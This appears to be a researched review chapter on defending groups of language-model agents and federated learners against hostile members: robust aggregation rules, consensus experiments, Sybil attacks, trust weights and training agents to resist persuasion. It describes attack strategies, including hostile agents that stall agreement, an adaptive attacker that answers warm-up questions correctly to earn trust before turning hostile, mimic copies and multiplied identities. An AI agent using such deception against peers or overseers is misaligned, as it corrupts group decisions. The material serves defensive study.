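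To see why three members are too few, suppose agent A tells B and C whether to buy or sell a share. B hears "buy" from A, but C says it heard "sell". Either A told them different things or C is lying, and B can't tell which. If B obeys A, a traitorous A could split the group, but if B defers to C, a traitorous C could overrule an honest A.

Adding a fourth agent, D, solves the problem. B, C and D each tell the other two what A told them, and each follows the majority of the three versions it has. If C is the traitor, B has "buy" from A and D and "sell" from C, so B buys, and D does the same. If A is the traitor and says "buy" to B and C but "sell" to D, the three honest agents all end up with two "buys" and one "sell", so they all buy.

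The theorem guarantees only that the honest agents agree, so if an honest A is mistaken, the others make the same mistake. The limit depends on the traitor being able to tell different agents different things. If every agent posts to one record that all can read, an honest majority is enough.

### Medians and trimmed means

When the answers are numbers, the group can combine them with a trimmed mean, which discards the f lowest and the f highest and averages the rest.

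Suppose seven agents estimate how many days a software project will take. Five honest agents say 40, 44, 45, 47 and 52. Two hostile agents want a late deadline and say 90 and 95. The mean of all seven estimates is 59 days. With f = 2, the rule discards 40, 44, 90 and 95 and averages 45, 47 and 52, which gives 48 days, compared with a mean of 45.6 for the honest agents alone.

The result can't leave the range of the honest answers. An answer above 52 would be kept only if two others were higher, which would take three hostile agents. The attackers can still shift the result within that range. If both had said 52, the rule would again have averaged 45, 47 and 52, so they would have shifted the result by the same 2.4 days without looking suspicious.

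The median takes trimming to its limit and keeps only the middle answer, here 47. It can withstand any hostile share below one half, but it wastes information when everyone is honest. If errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the median of a large group varies about as much as the mean of 64% of its members. Both rules depend on collecting answers before discussion, since a median taken after persuasion gives little protection.

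### Tests of agreement among language models

The theorem shows that a suitable procedure exists, but agents that have only a prompt and a goal may not follow one. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested this with a game in which no answer was better than any other. Each honest agent started with a random number from 0 to 50, and the group had to settle on one of those numbers. In each round, every agent sent the others a number with its reasons and then voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two thirds had voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

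With no hostile agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. Groups using the model Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs, and groups using the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16. A warning that hostile agents might be present lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were none. A one-line program that had each agent copy the lowest number would have succeeded in the first round.

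The researchers then added one to four hostile agents to groups of eight honest ones. Success fell further, mostly because the groups stalled. They rarely settled on a corrupted value.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the hostile agents were told to prevent agreement, so a stall counted as success, and they had no value of their own to promote. The voting rule also helped them. With four hostile agents among 12, the game could stop without their help only if all eight honest agents voted to stop it. The experiment shows that these groups are easy to block, but it provides little evidence about how easily an attacker could steer them.

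Anand and Pappas, of KTH in Sweden and the University of Pennsylvania, ran a similar game with 15 honest agents on a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. The agents saw only the numbers from the previous round, without reasons. By the theorem, 15 honest agents can withstand up to seven hostile ones. Yet with six hostile agents, the honest agents did not agree in any run, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the agents were not following a procedure that it covers.

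In a second version, a program removed the f highest and f lowest numbers before each honest agent saw the list. Agreement rose to about 100%, up from 30% in one comparison with four hostile agents. Many of these figures come from only ten runs, and the unfiltered results vary a lot between batches, but agreement was higher with the filter in nearly every batch. The filter added little on a sparser network, where the honest agents already agreed in most runs without it.

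The hostile agents were easy to filter out because they pushed towards the ends of the scale, some high and some low, and had not been told about the filter. The filter kept working even when there were more hostile agents than the theorem allows. Anand and Pappas note that a subtler attacker could evade it by staying within the range of the honest agents' values.

They also tested a wrongly set filter. With f set to 6 and no hostile agents, agreement rose from 60% to 100%. Removing 12 of 15 numbers left each agent with about three that were close together, which made agreement easy. Discarding honest agents' numbers did no harm in this game because no number was more accurate than another, but on a question with a right answer, the same filter could discard the best evidence.

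### Rules for written answers

Written answers have no numerical order, so a robust rule for combining them has to work on scores. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, July 2025) proposes a scheme with no lead agent. Worker agents answer a question separately, and evaluator agents mark every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logic. The scheme combines each answer's marks with a geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' sets of marks. It then selects the answer with the highest combined score.

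On 100 exam questions, the scheme chose the right answer 71% of the time, compared with 64% and 50% for two kinds of voting on a leader's proposal. Jo and Park simulated the voting results by assuming that voters would accept an answer ranked about a third of the way down the list in one case and in the middle in the other.

A single worked example added hostile evaluators to a group of eight honest ones. The hostile evaluators gave a hostile worker full marks and everyone else zero. A correct answer still won with six hostile evaluators, but the hostile worker won with seven, even though honest evaluators were in the majority. A geometric median limits how far a minority can move a score, but a limited move can still change the ranking.

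The honest evaluators also made mistakes. In the same example, one wrong answer scored 83.0 and one correct answer only 55.6. A robust rule can't correct this kind of error because most of the evaluators share it.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) criticises this scheme as fragile when evaluators' scores vary widely. It proposes instead that each agent score its peers' answers itself, drop up to f of those that score lower than its own, and revise its answer after reading the rest. In a test on competition mathematics with four honest agents running GPT-5.6-sol and three hostile agents, the honest agents' accuracy fell from 100% to 93% after six rounds. Under an older method that relies on each agent's stated confidence, it fell to 10% because the hostile agents claimed to be certain.

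The 3f + 1 bound allows at most two hostile agents out of seven, and here there were three. The honest agents coped because they could check the mathematics instead of counting votes, but they would still have done better without reading anyone else's answers. Weaker models had more to gain. In one set of tests with a hostile agent present, accuracy among the weakest honest agents rose from 42% to 55%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent could mark down correct peers and persist in its own error.

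### When the outlier is right

A rule that discards outliers can't distinguish a hostile agent from an honest one with information that most of the others lack. Suppose a city asks seven agents to estimate the cost of repairing a bridge, in thousands of dollars. Four honest agents have read the standard inspection and estimate 20, 21, 23 and 24. Two more honest agents have also read a diver's report of damage below the waterline and estimate 60 and 62. The true cost is 61. The seventh agent is hostile and might want to inflate the estimate or keep it low.

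| Combining rule | Hostile agent says 95 | Hostile agent says 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 43.6 | 33.1 |
| Trimmed mean, f = 1 | 38.0 | 30.0 |
| Trimmed mean, f = 2 | 35.7 | 23.0 |
| Median | 24 | 23 |

When the hostile agent submits 95, trimming removes its answer and brings the result closer to 35, the mean of the six honest estimates. Designers of robust rules aim for this, but here it moves the result further from the true cost because most of the honest agents lack the decisive fact.

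The outcome is worse when the hostile agent says 22. With f = 2, the rule discards both agents that read the diver's report and keeps the hostile one, so the result is 23, which does not reflect the damage below the waterline.

Adjusting the rule can't solve this. The same seven numbers could come from a panel where 60 and 62 are the hostile answers and the repair really costs about 22. A rule that uses only the numbers must return the same result in both cases, so it is badly wrong in at least one of them.

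*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) formalizes the argument. Suppose a rule is built to withstand g hostile members, and all but g members give the same answer. The rule must return that answer, because the g dissenters might all be hostile. If five members answer 0 and two answer 1, a rule built for two attackers must return 0, even if all seven are honest and their mean is 2/7.

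The paper also puts a price on this caution. Let κ be the rule's worst squared error relative to the variance of the honest answers. With n members, of whom f are actually hostile:

κ ≥ g/(n − f − g)

With seven honest members, κ is at least 0.4 when the rule is designed to tolerate two attackers and at least 0.75 when it is designed to tolerate three. Guarding against attackers that don't exist therefore worsens the combined result whenever honest members disagree.

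### Evidence from training on unlike data

Machine-learning researchers faced this problem in federated learning, where members such as hospitals or phones train one shared model without pooling their data. Each member sends a proposed change to the model, called an update, and a server combines the updates. Most early combining rules designed to resist hostile members assumed that honest members held similar data.

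*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020; final version 2022) shows that a defence such as taking the median can reduce accuracy when honest members hold different data. Twenty honest members trained a model to read handwritten digits, some of which were much rarer than others. When the members had similar data, the plain average of their updates gave 98.8% accuracy and the median gave 97.7%. When they had different data, the average still gave 98.8%, but the median gave only 80.4%. The model trained with the median had learned mainly the most common digits, and since there was no attacker, the defence caused the whole loss.

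The same paper proves that some error is unavoidable in the worst case, because the server can't tell whether an odd update comes from an attacker or from an honest member with unusual data. This error grows with the share of hostile members and with the spread among honest members. An exception arises when one model can fit every honest member's data, because the honest members' updates then become more alike as training continues.

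Karimireddy and colleagues recommend two partial remedies. The first, bucketing, shuffles the members into small groups, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages. In the bridge example, a dissenter at 60 paired with an agent at 20 would enter as 40, which is less likely to look like an outlier. Bucketing raised the median's accuracy from 80.4% to 95.6%. But one hostile member contaminates its whole group, so pairing can double the share of hostile inputs.

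Centred clipping limits how far each answer can pull the result, without discarding any. If the bridge panel starts from 23 and caps each pull at 10, the answers of 60 and 62 count as 33. With the hostile agent at 22, the result is 25.1, which is still far too low, but the dissenters have some effect. In the digit test, clipping and the plain average both scored 98.8%.

In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) objected that earlier error bounds assumed a fixed limit on how much honest updates can differ, which fails even for simple regression. They instead let the differences grow with the size of the average update, at a rate B. No rule can then withstand a hostile share of 1/(2 + B²) or more, so the limit falls as honest members differ more. At B = 1, it is one third instead of one half.

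In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) considered attackers that can only mislabel their own data, for example by marking spam as genuine email, and that otherwise follow the protocol. If the honest participants' data differ enough from one another, the plain average does better than the robust rules, because mislabelling does limited harm while the robust rules discard useful updates. Something similar could hold for agents that must answer on a fixed scale. If seven agents give scores from 0 to 100, one hostile agent can move the plain mean by at most about 14 points.

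Tests on real hospital data suggest that these rules disadvantage unusual members, whatever their size. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) compared eight rules on three medical datasets, each from four to six hospitals or regions. The median gave only about half of an equal share of influence to the smallest hospital in the heart disease data and to the largest centre in the skin lesion data. With no attacker, the median lowered accuracy on skin lesions from 49.6% to 44.3% but raised it on heart disease from 70.9% to 72.8%. Centred clipping caused almost no loss of accuracy on any of the three datasets.

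Malkani also found that giving larger members more weight can let one member control the result. One centre held 53.4% of the skin images, so a median weighted by amount of data returned that centre's update. When that centre turned hostile, accuracy fell to about 12% under most attacks. A system that weights agents by their track record faces the same risk, since any agent with more than half the weight decides a weighted median alone.

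The most promising way around the dilemma is to give the rule information besides the answers. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared filters in a form of training that gives extra weight to members the model serves badly. Those members send large updates, as an attacker might, and a filter based on size rejected 22% to 36% of the honest updates from the worst-served members. A filter that compared updates with a small set of trusted examples rejected at most 9.7% of those updates and caught 86% to 99.8% of hostile ones. It still missed one type of attack entirely on a news-sorting task, and an attack designed to imitate honest updates lowered accuracy on an image task from 82.4% to 65.6%.

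For the bridge panel, the diver's report is the equivalent of a trusted example. The city can't tell from the number alone whether an answer of 60 comes from knowledge or malice, but it can ask the two dissenters for their source and check it. The combining rule could therefore flag outlying answers for review before discarding them.

### One owner with many identities

All these guarantees depend on how many members are hostile, so a Sybil attack, in which one owner adds many agents, defeats them. Suppose the owner of the two hostile agents in the software example adds a third, which submits an estimate of 92 days. The trimmed mean with f = 2 now keeps 45, 47, 52 and 90, and the combined estimate rises from 48 to 58.5 days. Raising f doesn't help for long, because the owner can keep adding agents until they outnumber the honest ones.

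Under the 3f + 1 bound, 100 honest agents can withstand 49 hostile ones, but a fiftieth breaks the guarantee. Moltbook had an average of close to 90 agents per known owner, so a single owner with that many would have enough to break it.

John Douceur showed in 2002 that, without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, one attacker can always pose as many participants, except under unrealistic assumptions. The experiments on agreement avoid the problem by fixing the membership in advance, and Berdoz and colleagues explicitly rule out forged identities. Jo and Park give each agent a cryptographic key for signing its messages. A key can prove that two messages came from the same identity, but not that two identities belong to different owners.

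An operator can tie identities to something scarce, such as a verified person, a registered company or a cash deposit. This makes an attack more expensive but not impossible, since an attacker may hire people, register companies or pay the deposits. Verification also shuts out honest participants who need to stay anonymous. If the operator knows who owns each agent, it can give each owner one vote, however many agents that owner runs. But a company running honest agents for many customers would then also get only one vote.

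When owners are unknown, the operator can discount agents that behave like copies, using the formula for the effective number of inputs to estimate how much. If 90 identities make errors that correlate at 0.95, they count as about 1.05 independent votes. If the attacker varies the models and wording until the correlation falls to 0.3, the identities count as about 3.2 votes. But if the attacker adds enough random variation to make the errors look independent, all 90 votes count in full.

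Similar answers are poor evidence of copying, because honest agents that are right will agree. Shared mistakes on questions with known answers are better evidence. This test would also flag honest agents that run on the same model, but those agents deserve less combined weight too.

An attacker can also exploit a rule that discounts near-identical answers. Karimireddy and colleagues describe a "mimic" attack, in which hostile members copy one honest member. No filter can pick out the copies, because they are identical to honest work. With five mimics among 25 members holding unlike data, the plain average gave 92.7% accuracy and the median 64.3%. In that attack, the copies gave the chosen member too much influence. If the operator counted near-copies as one vote, the honest member would instead share a single vote with five impostors. An attacker could then weaken a well-informed dissenter's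 influence by repeating its answer. The operator could make this much harder by preventing agents from reading each other's answers before submitting their own.

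## Tests of agents and discussions made harder to sway

A hostile agent may change other agents' answers before a combining rule receives them, so several research teams have tried to protect the agents or the discussion itself. The simplest way is to make agents slower to change their answers, but this may also make them slower to correct their mistakes. A good trial measures both effects, checks how the group performs without an attacker, and lets the attacker respond to the defence, but most trials do only part of this.

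### Trust based on past answers

The averaging equations predict that an attacker loses influence when honest agents give its messages less weight. Abedini and colleagues tested this by having the system's owner score each agent on questions with known answers. The owner added a trust weight, such as 0.65, to each message. Agents were prompted to add up the weights behind each option and follow the high-trust consensus instead of the simple majority. No agent could see or change its own weight.

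In the warm-up version, the agents answered ten test questions before the real ones, and each agent's weight was the square of its accuracy, so an agent that got 80% right had a weight of 0.64 from then on. In the spot-check version, every agent started with a weight of 0.5, and the owner adjusted the weights using a random fifth of the real questions. A third version combined the two. The table shows how often the attacker moved honest agents from a right answer to a wrong one, averaged over tasks and network structures.

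| Language model | No trust weights | Spot checks | Warm-up | Warm-up, adaptive attacker | Both, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

When the attacker did not try to earn trust, the warm-up helped all five models, while spot checks helped four and made MiniMax easier to mislead.

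The adaptive attacker answered the warm-up questions correctly and then turned hostile. It could distinguish warm-up questions from later ones, which the researchers consider the worst case. An attacker with a perfect record and four honest peers that each scored 80% would hold 28% of the total weight instead of an equal share of 20%. The instruction to follow high-trust agents probably caused the rest of the damage. Adding spot checks greatly reduced the damage, but for three of the five models the attack still worked more often than with no trust weights.

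An attacker might do better still by answering correctly at first and arguing for something else in later rounds. It would not lose trust, because the owner scores only an agent's first answer to each question. The adaptive attacker in the test did not try this strategy.

The comparison measured only how often attacks succeeded, so it doesn't show how much trust weights harm a group that has no attacker. One likely harm is that an honest agent with a poor record loses influence even when it alone has the decisive fact. The owner also needs known-answer questions that look like the real ones, or the attacker can recognize them and behave well only on those.

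### Training agents to keep their answers

Ju and colleagues trained the honest agents themselves. They ran their insider against these agents and collected the messages each agent had read before replying. For each set of messages, they had the model write several new replies. They labeled a reply consistent if its answer matched the one the same agent had given in the same debate without the insider, and swayed if it did not. They then trained the model to prefer consistent replies.

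The trained agents were right 68.8% of the time under attack, compared with 25.4% for untrained ones. Three defences that filter messages or restrict which agents can communicate left accuracy between 32% and 46%. The training also raised accuracy from 42.8% to 68.1% against another team's persuader, which the agents had not met before.

After the training, accuracy in ordinary debates rose from 68.9% to 71.3%. But the insider never learned from the trained agents' replies, and those agents had trained on an earlier version of it. An attacker retrained against them might recover some of its influence.

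The training rewards consistency rather than truth, so an agent that would have been wrong without the insider learns to stay wrong. Overall accuracy can't show whether the trained agents still accept good corrections, because it would stay the same if they lost as many helpful changes as harmful ones.

### Whether resistant agents still accept correction

An earlier paper, *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), measured both resistance to persuasion and acceptance of it, and found that training for resistance alone had substantial drawbacks. Two small models argued over trivia questions, writing several alternative replies at each turn. The researchers scored each reply by how many right answers followed from it, then trained models to prefer the high-scoring replies, using only cases that called for resistance, only cases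 that called for acceptance, or an equal mix.

In each table cell, the first figure is how often the model kept a correct answer under pressure, and the second is how often it accepted a correct answer in place of a wrong one.

| Language model | No extra training | Resistance only | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25% / 66% | 65% / 22% | 53% / 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27% / 59% | 55% / 19% | 62% / 60% |
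| Llama-3.1-70B | 55% / 62% | 51% / 14% | 80% / 69% |

Resistance training made all three models reject most corrections. It didn't even help the largest model keep its right answers, perhaps because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions. The equal mix avoided most of these problems. It also made the 70B model a better partner for an untrained 8B model, raising the pair's average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2%.

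Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that a model trained on the mix switched answers when it assigned the new answer a higher probability than its own. The other side's apparent confidence made no significant difference. This rule is sensible, but a falsehood chosen for its plausibility could still persuade the model, and the opponents in these tests did not adapt.

Instructions show a similar trade-off. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 open models on questions, first alone and then alongside scripted peers that all gave the same answer. It defined resistance as the share of right answers a model kept when the peers were wrong, and receptivity as the share of wrong answers it corrected when the peers were right.

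On general-knowledge questions, all five instructions that demanded an immediate answer raised average resistance and lowered receptivity. The strongest, called Reflection, raised resistance by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. The researchers wrote another to avoid this trade-off. It told the model to decide on the merits and change its answer only for a reason it could name, but it still raised resistance by 4.9 points and lowered receptivity by 10.7.

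Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the peers are wrong. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time alone, and its peers are always unanimous and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. For every hundred questions with wrong peers, Reflection preserves 0.75 × 7.9, or 5.9, right answers. For every hundred with right peers, it loses 0.25 × 15.3, or 3.8, corrections. It therefore improves accuracy only if the peers are wrong more than 39% of the time. On graduate-level science questions, which the models got right only 37% of the time alone, the same calculation gives a threshold of 77%. Resistance is most useful for a competent agent that is likely to be attacked, and it is a poor default for an agent that often needs help.

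Lost corrections can reduce the group's accuracy too. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that debates seldom overturned a wrong consensus, but that these reversals contributed most to final accuracy.

Step-by-step reasoning was the one exception Hussain and Nielbo found. In 20 subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics, reasoning before answering raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. It made little difference in the other 37 subjects, which depend on recall. On the graduate-level science questions, where these models often can't complete the reasoning, it raised resistance by 4.7 points but lowered receptivity by 10.0. The researchers divided the subjects after seeing the overall pattern, but an independent rater who knew only their rule classified 56 of the 57 the same way.

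Models also abandoned their own right answers less often when one peer in the group gave the right answer, 15.3% of the time instead of 22.8%. A "devil's advocate" that offered a second wrong answer made almost no difference, so a designer gains little by adding a dissenter unless the dissenter is correct.

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) found the same trade-off in four smaller models with six scripted peers. Asking the models to reflect cut harmful changes from 63.9% to 41.2% when all the peers were wrong, and helpful changes from 52.7% to 33.4% when all were right. Step-by-step reasoning also reduced both. The models' earlier reasoning stayed in the conversation, and they tended to stick to it even when it was wrong.

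The evidence for the claim in that paper's title is weaker. Harmful changes rose by 47.3 points when all the peers gave the same wrong answer, while helpful changes rose by 18.8 when they all gave the right one. But in the baseline for both figures, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. That baseline already favours the right answer, which makes the first increase larger and the second smaller. In the tests by Hussain and Nielbo, unanimous peers misled models on 22.8% of the general-knowledge questions the models had answered correctly and corrected them on 59.6% of those they had answered wrongly.

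*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025) tested models in simulated quiz contests with peers of varying reliability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, gave the best overall performance but also made the models easier to influence.

### Private first answers and shorter messages

An operator can have every agent answer before it reads anyone else's answer. This protects the group only if the system counts those first answers. In the tests by Qu and colleagues, every model answered alone first and could still see that answer later, yet most abandoned correct answers when all six peers disagreed.

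Counting first answers can also discard what a group gains from discussion. In the debates by Amayuelas and colleagues, a vote on the first answers would have prevented all the losses the GPT-3.5 groups suffered during discussion, but it would also have erased the GPT-4o groups' gains on two of the four tests.

Fadel and colleagues also recommend collecting judgements before agents interact, because 62% to 69% of the groups' total loss of variance occurred by the second round. That figure overstates the effect of reading other agents' messages, because agents working alone also showed most of this early loss.

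Telling an agent to think before it reads its peers' messages is a weaker measure than withholding them. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) uses a prompt that asks each agent to work through the key steps again before reading its peers' answers, and to consider only objections that identify a specific error. But the prompt places those answers above the instruction, so the model has already processed them when it reaches the instruction. The operator could avoid this by asking for the agent's reasoning first and sending the answers in a later step.

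The evidence for limiting message length is mostly indirect. A limit would remove the advantage that hostile peers gained from longer arguments in the tests by Ko and colleagues. But it would not stop a persuasive agent, since the insider trained by Ju and colleagues did damage with short arguments. A tight limit could also make honest agents leave out facts, as probably happened in the discussions that Wan and colleagues studied. None of these studies compared the same debate under attack with and without a length limit for all agents.

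### Mixing model families

Adding a model from another family can help or hurt a panel, depending on whether the added model is honest. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* compared a panel of three copies of Llama-3.1-70B with panels in which gpt-oss-120b replaced one copy. After five rounds of debate on competition mathematics, the honest agents were right 42% of the time in the all-Llama panel, 71% with an honest gpt-oss-120b and 22% with a hostile one.

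The study calculates how high the chance of the newcomer being hostile must be before adding it does more harm than good. Its figures for this panel put that break-even point at about 98%, which makes mixing look safe in almost any circumstances because the calculation uses only the share of answer changes that were harmful. That share was already 89% in the all-Llama panel, so a hostile agent could hardly raise it. If the calculation uses final accuracy instead, an honest newcomer adds 29 points and a hostile one removes 20, which puts the break-even point at about 59%.

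Mixing models also helped when the panel already included a hostile agent, though much less with a stronger model than in the Llama test described earlier. On a panel of GPT-4.1 copies, one of them hostile, replacing one honest copy with gpt-oss-120b reduced the share of spoiled questions from 9.1% to 5.4% in mathematics and from 7.3% to 2.6% in university-level science. The attacker followed a fixed prompt and did not adapt to the new panel.

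### Prompts that preserve variety

Fadel and colleagues tested three prompt strategies on their groups of 25 agents, all honest. In the first, Private Anchor, each agent writes a private view before writing its public message. Under the public prompt, it must give its own view a weight of 75% to 95%, with the highest weight when several neighbours have just moved the same way without giving reasons. In Role-Grounding Reasoning, each agent must start from a concern specific to its job, such as a nurse's experience of patients in hot weather, and cannot use agreement as a reason.

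The third and most effective strategy, Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate, changes each round as follows:

1. A program removes the names from the neighbours' messages and merges near-duplicates, so that ten versions of one argument no longer look like ten arguments.
2. It groups the remaining messages into those for and those against, shuffles each group, and adds a note that the number of arguments is not itself a reason.
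3. If a side has shrunk to 30% or less of both the agent's neighbours and the whole group, the program shows that side's recent messages again, marked as earlier.
4. The agent answers twice, once with the arguments in favour listed first and once with those against listed first. Its position changes only if both answers move in the same direction, and then only by the smaller of the two moves.
5. If an agent has kept the same non-neutral position for two rounds, a separate writer argues the opposite case to it and the agent answers again.

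For example, if an agent would move one step towards "against" under one order and two steps under the other, it moves one step. If it would stay put under at least one order, it does not move.

The table compares the strategies with the same groups without them. Variance started at 0.573, and the last column averages only the runs in which it fell by half.

| Strategy | Variance after ten rounds | Runs that kept more variance | Average round in which variance had halved |
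|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | – | 2.84 |
| Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate | 0.226 | 84 of 108 | 3.95 |
| Role-Grounding Reasoning | 0.187 | 74 of 108 | 3.64 |
| Private Anchor, public messages | 0.179 | 65 of 108 | 3.88 |
| Private Anchor, private views | 0.169 | 68 of 108 | 2.85 |

The order-balanced strategy doubled the remaining variance and delayed the halving by about one round. No group using it ended in complete agreement, compared with 21 of the 108 groups without it. Groups using the strategy still ended with less variance than agents working alone (0.324).

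Part of the gain may come from making agents harder to sway in general. Requiring two answers to agree and then taking the smaller move slows every change, whether or not the argument behind it is good. Fadel and colleagues did not measure the quality of arguments, and their questions had no right answers, so the trial can't show whether agents using this strategy would still accept a correct objection. They also tested each strategy only as a whole, so the trial can't show how much each of the five steps contributes.

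Two of the strategies also used the model that scored the agents' positions, so their measured gains are not fully independent of that model. The order-balanced strategy needs at least two answers from each agent in every round after the first, and Private Anchor needs four or five model calls. Role-Grounding Reasoning needs no extra calls.

A delay helps only if the discussion ends before the loss grows as large as it would have been without the delay, so the researchers recommend combining these strategies with a limit on the number of rounds. Wynn and colleagues give another reason for a limit. In their debates, agents that had kept a correct answer in the first round were less able to keep it after the second.
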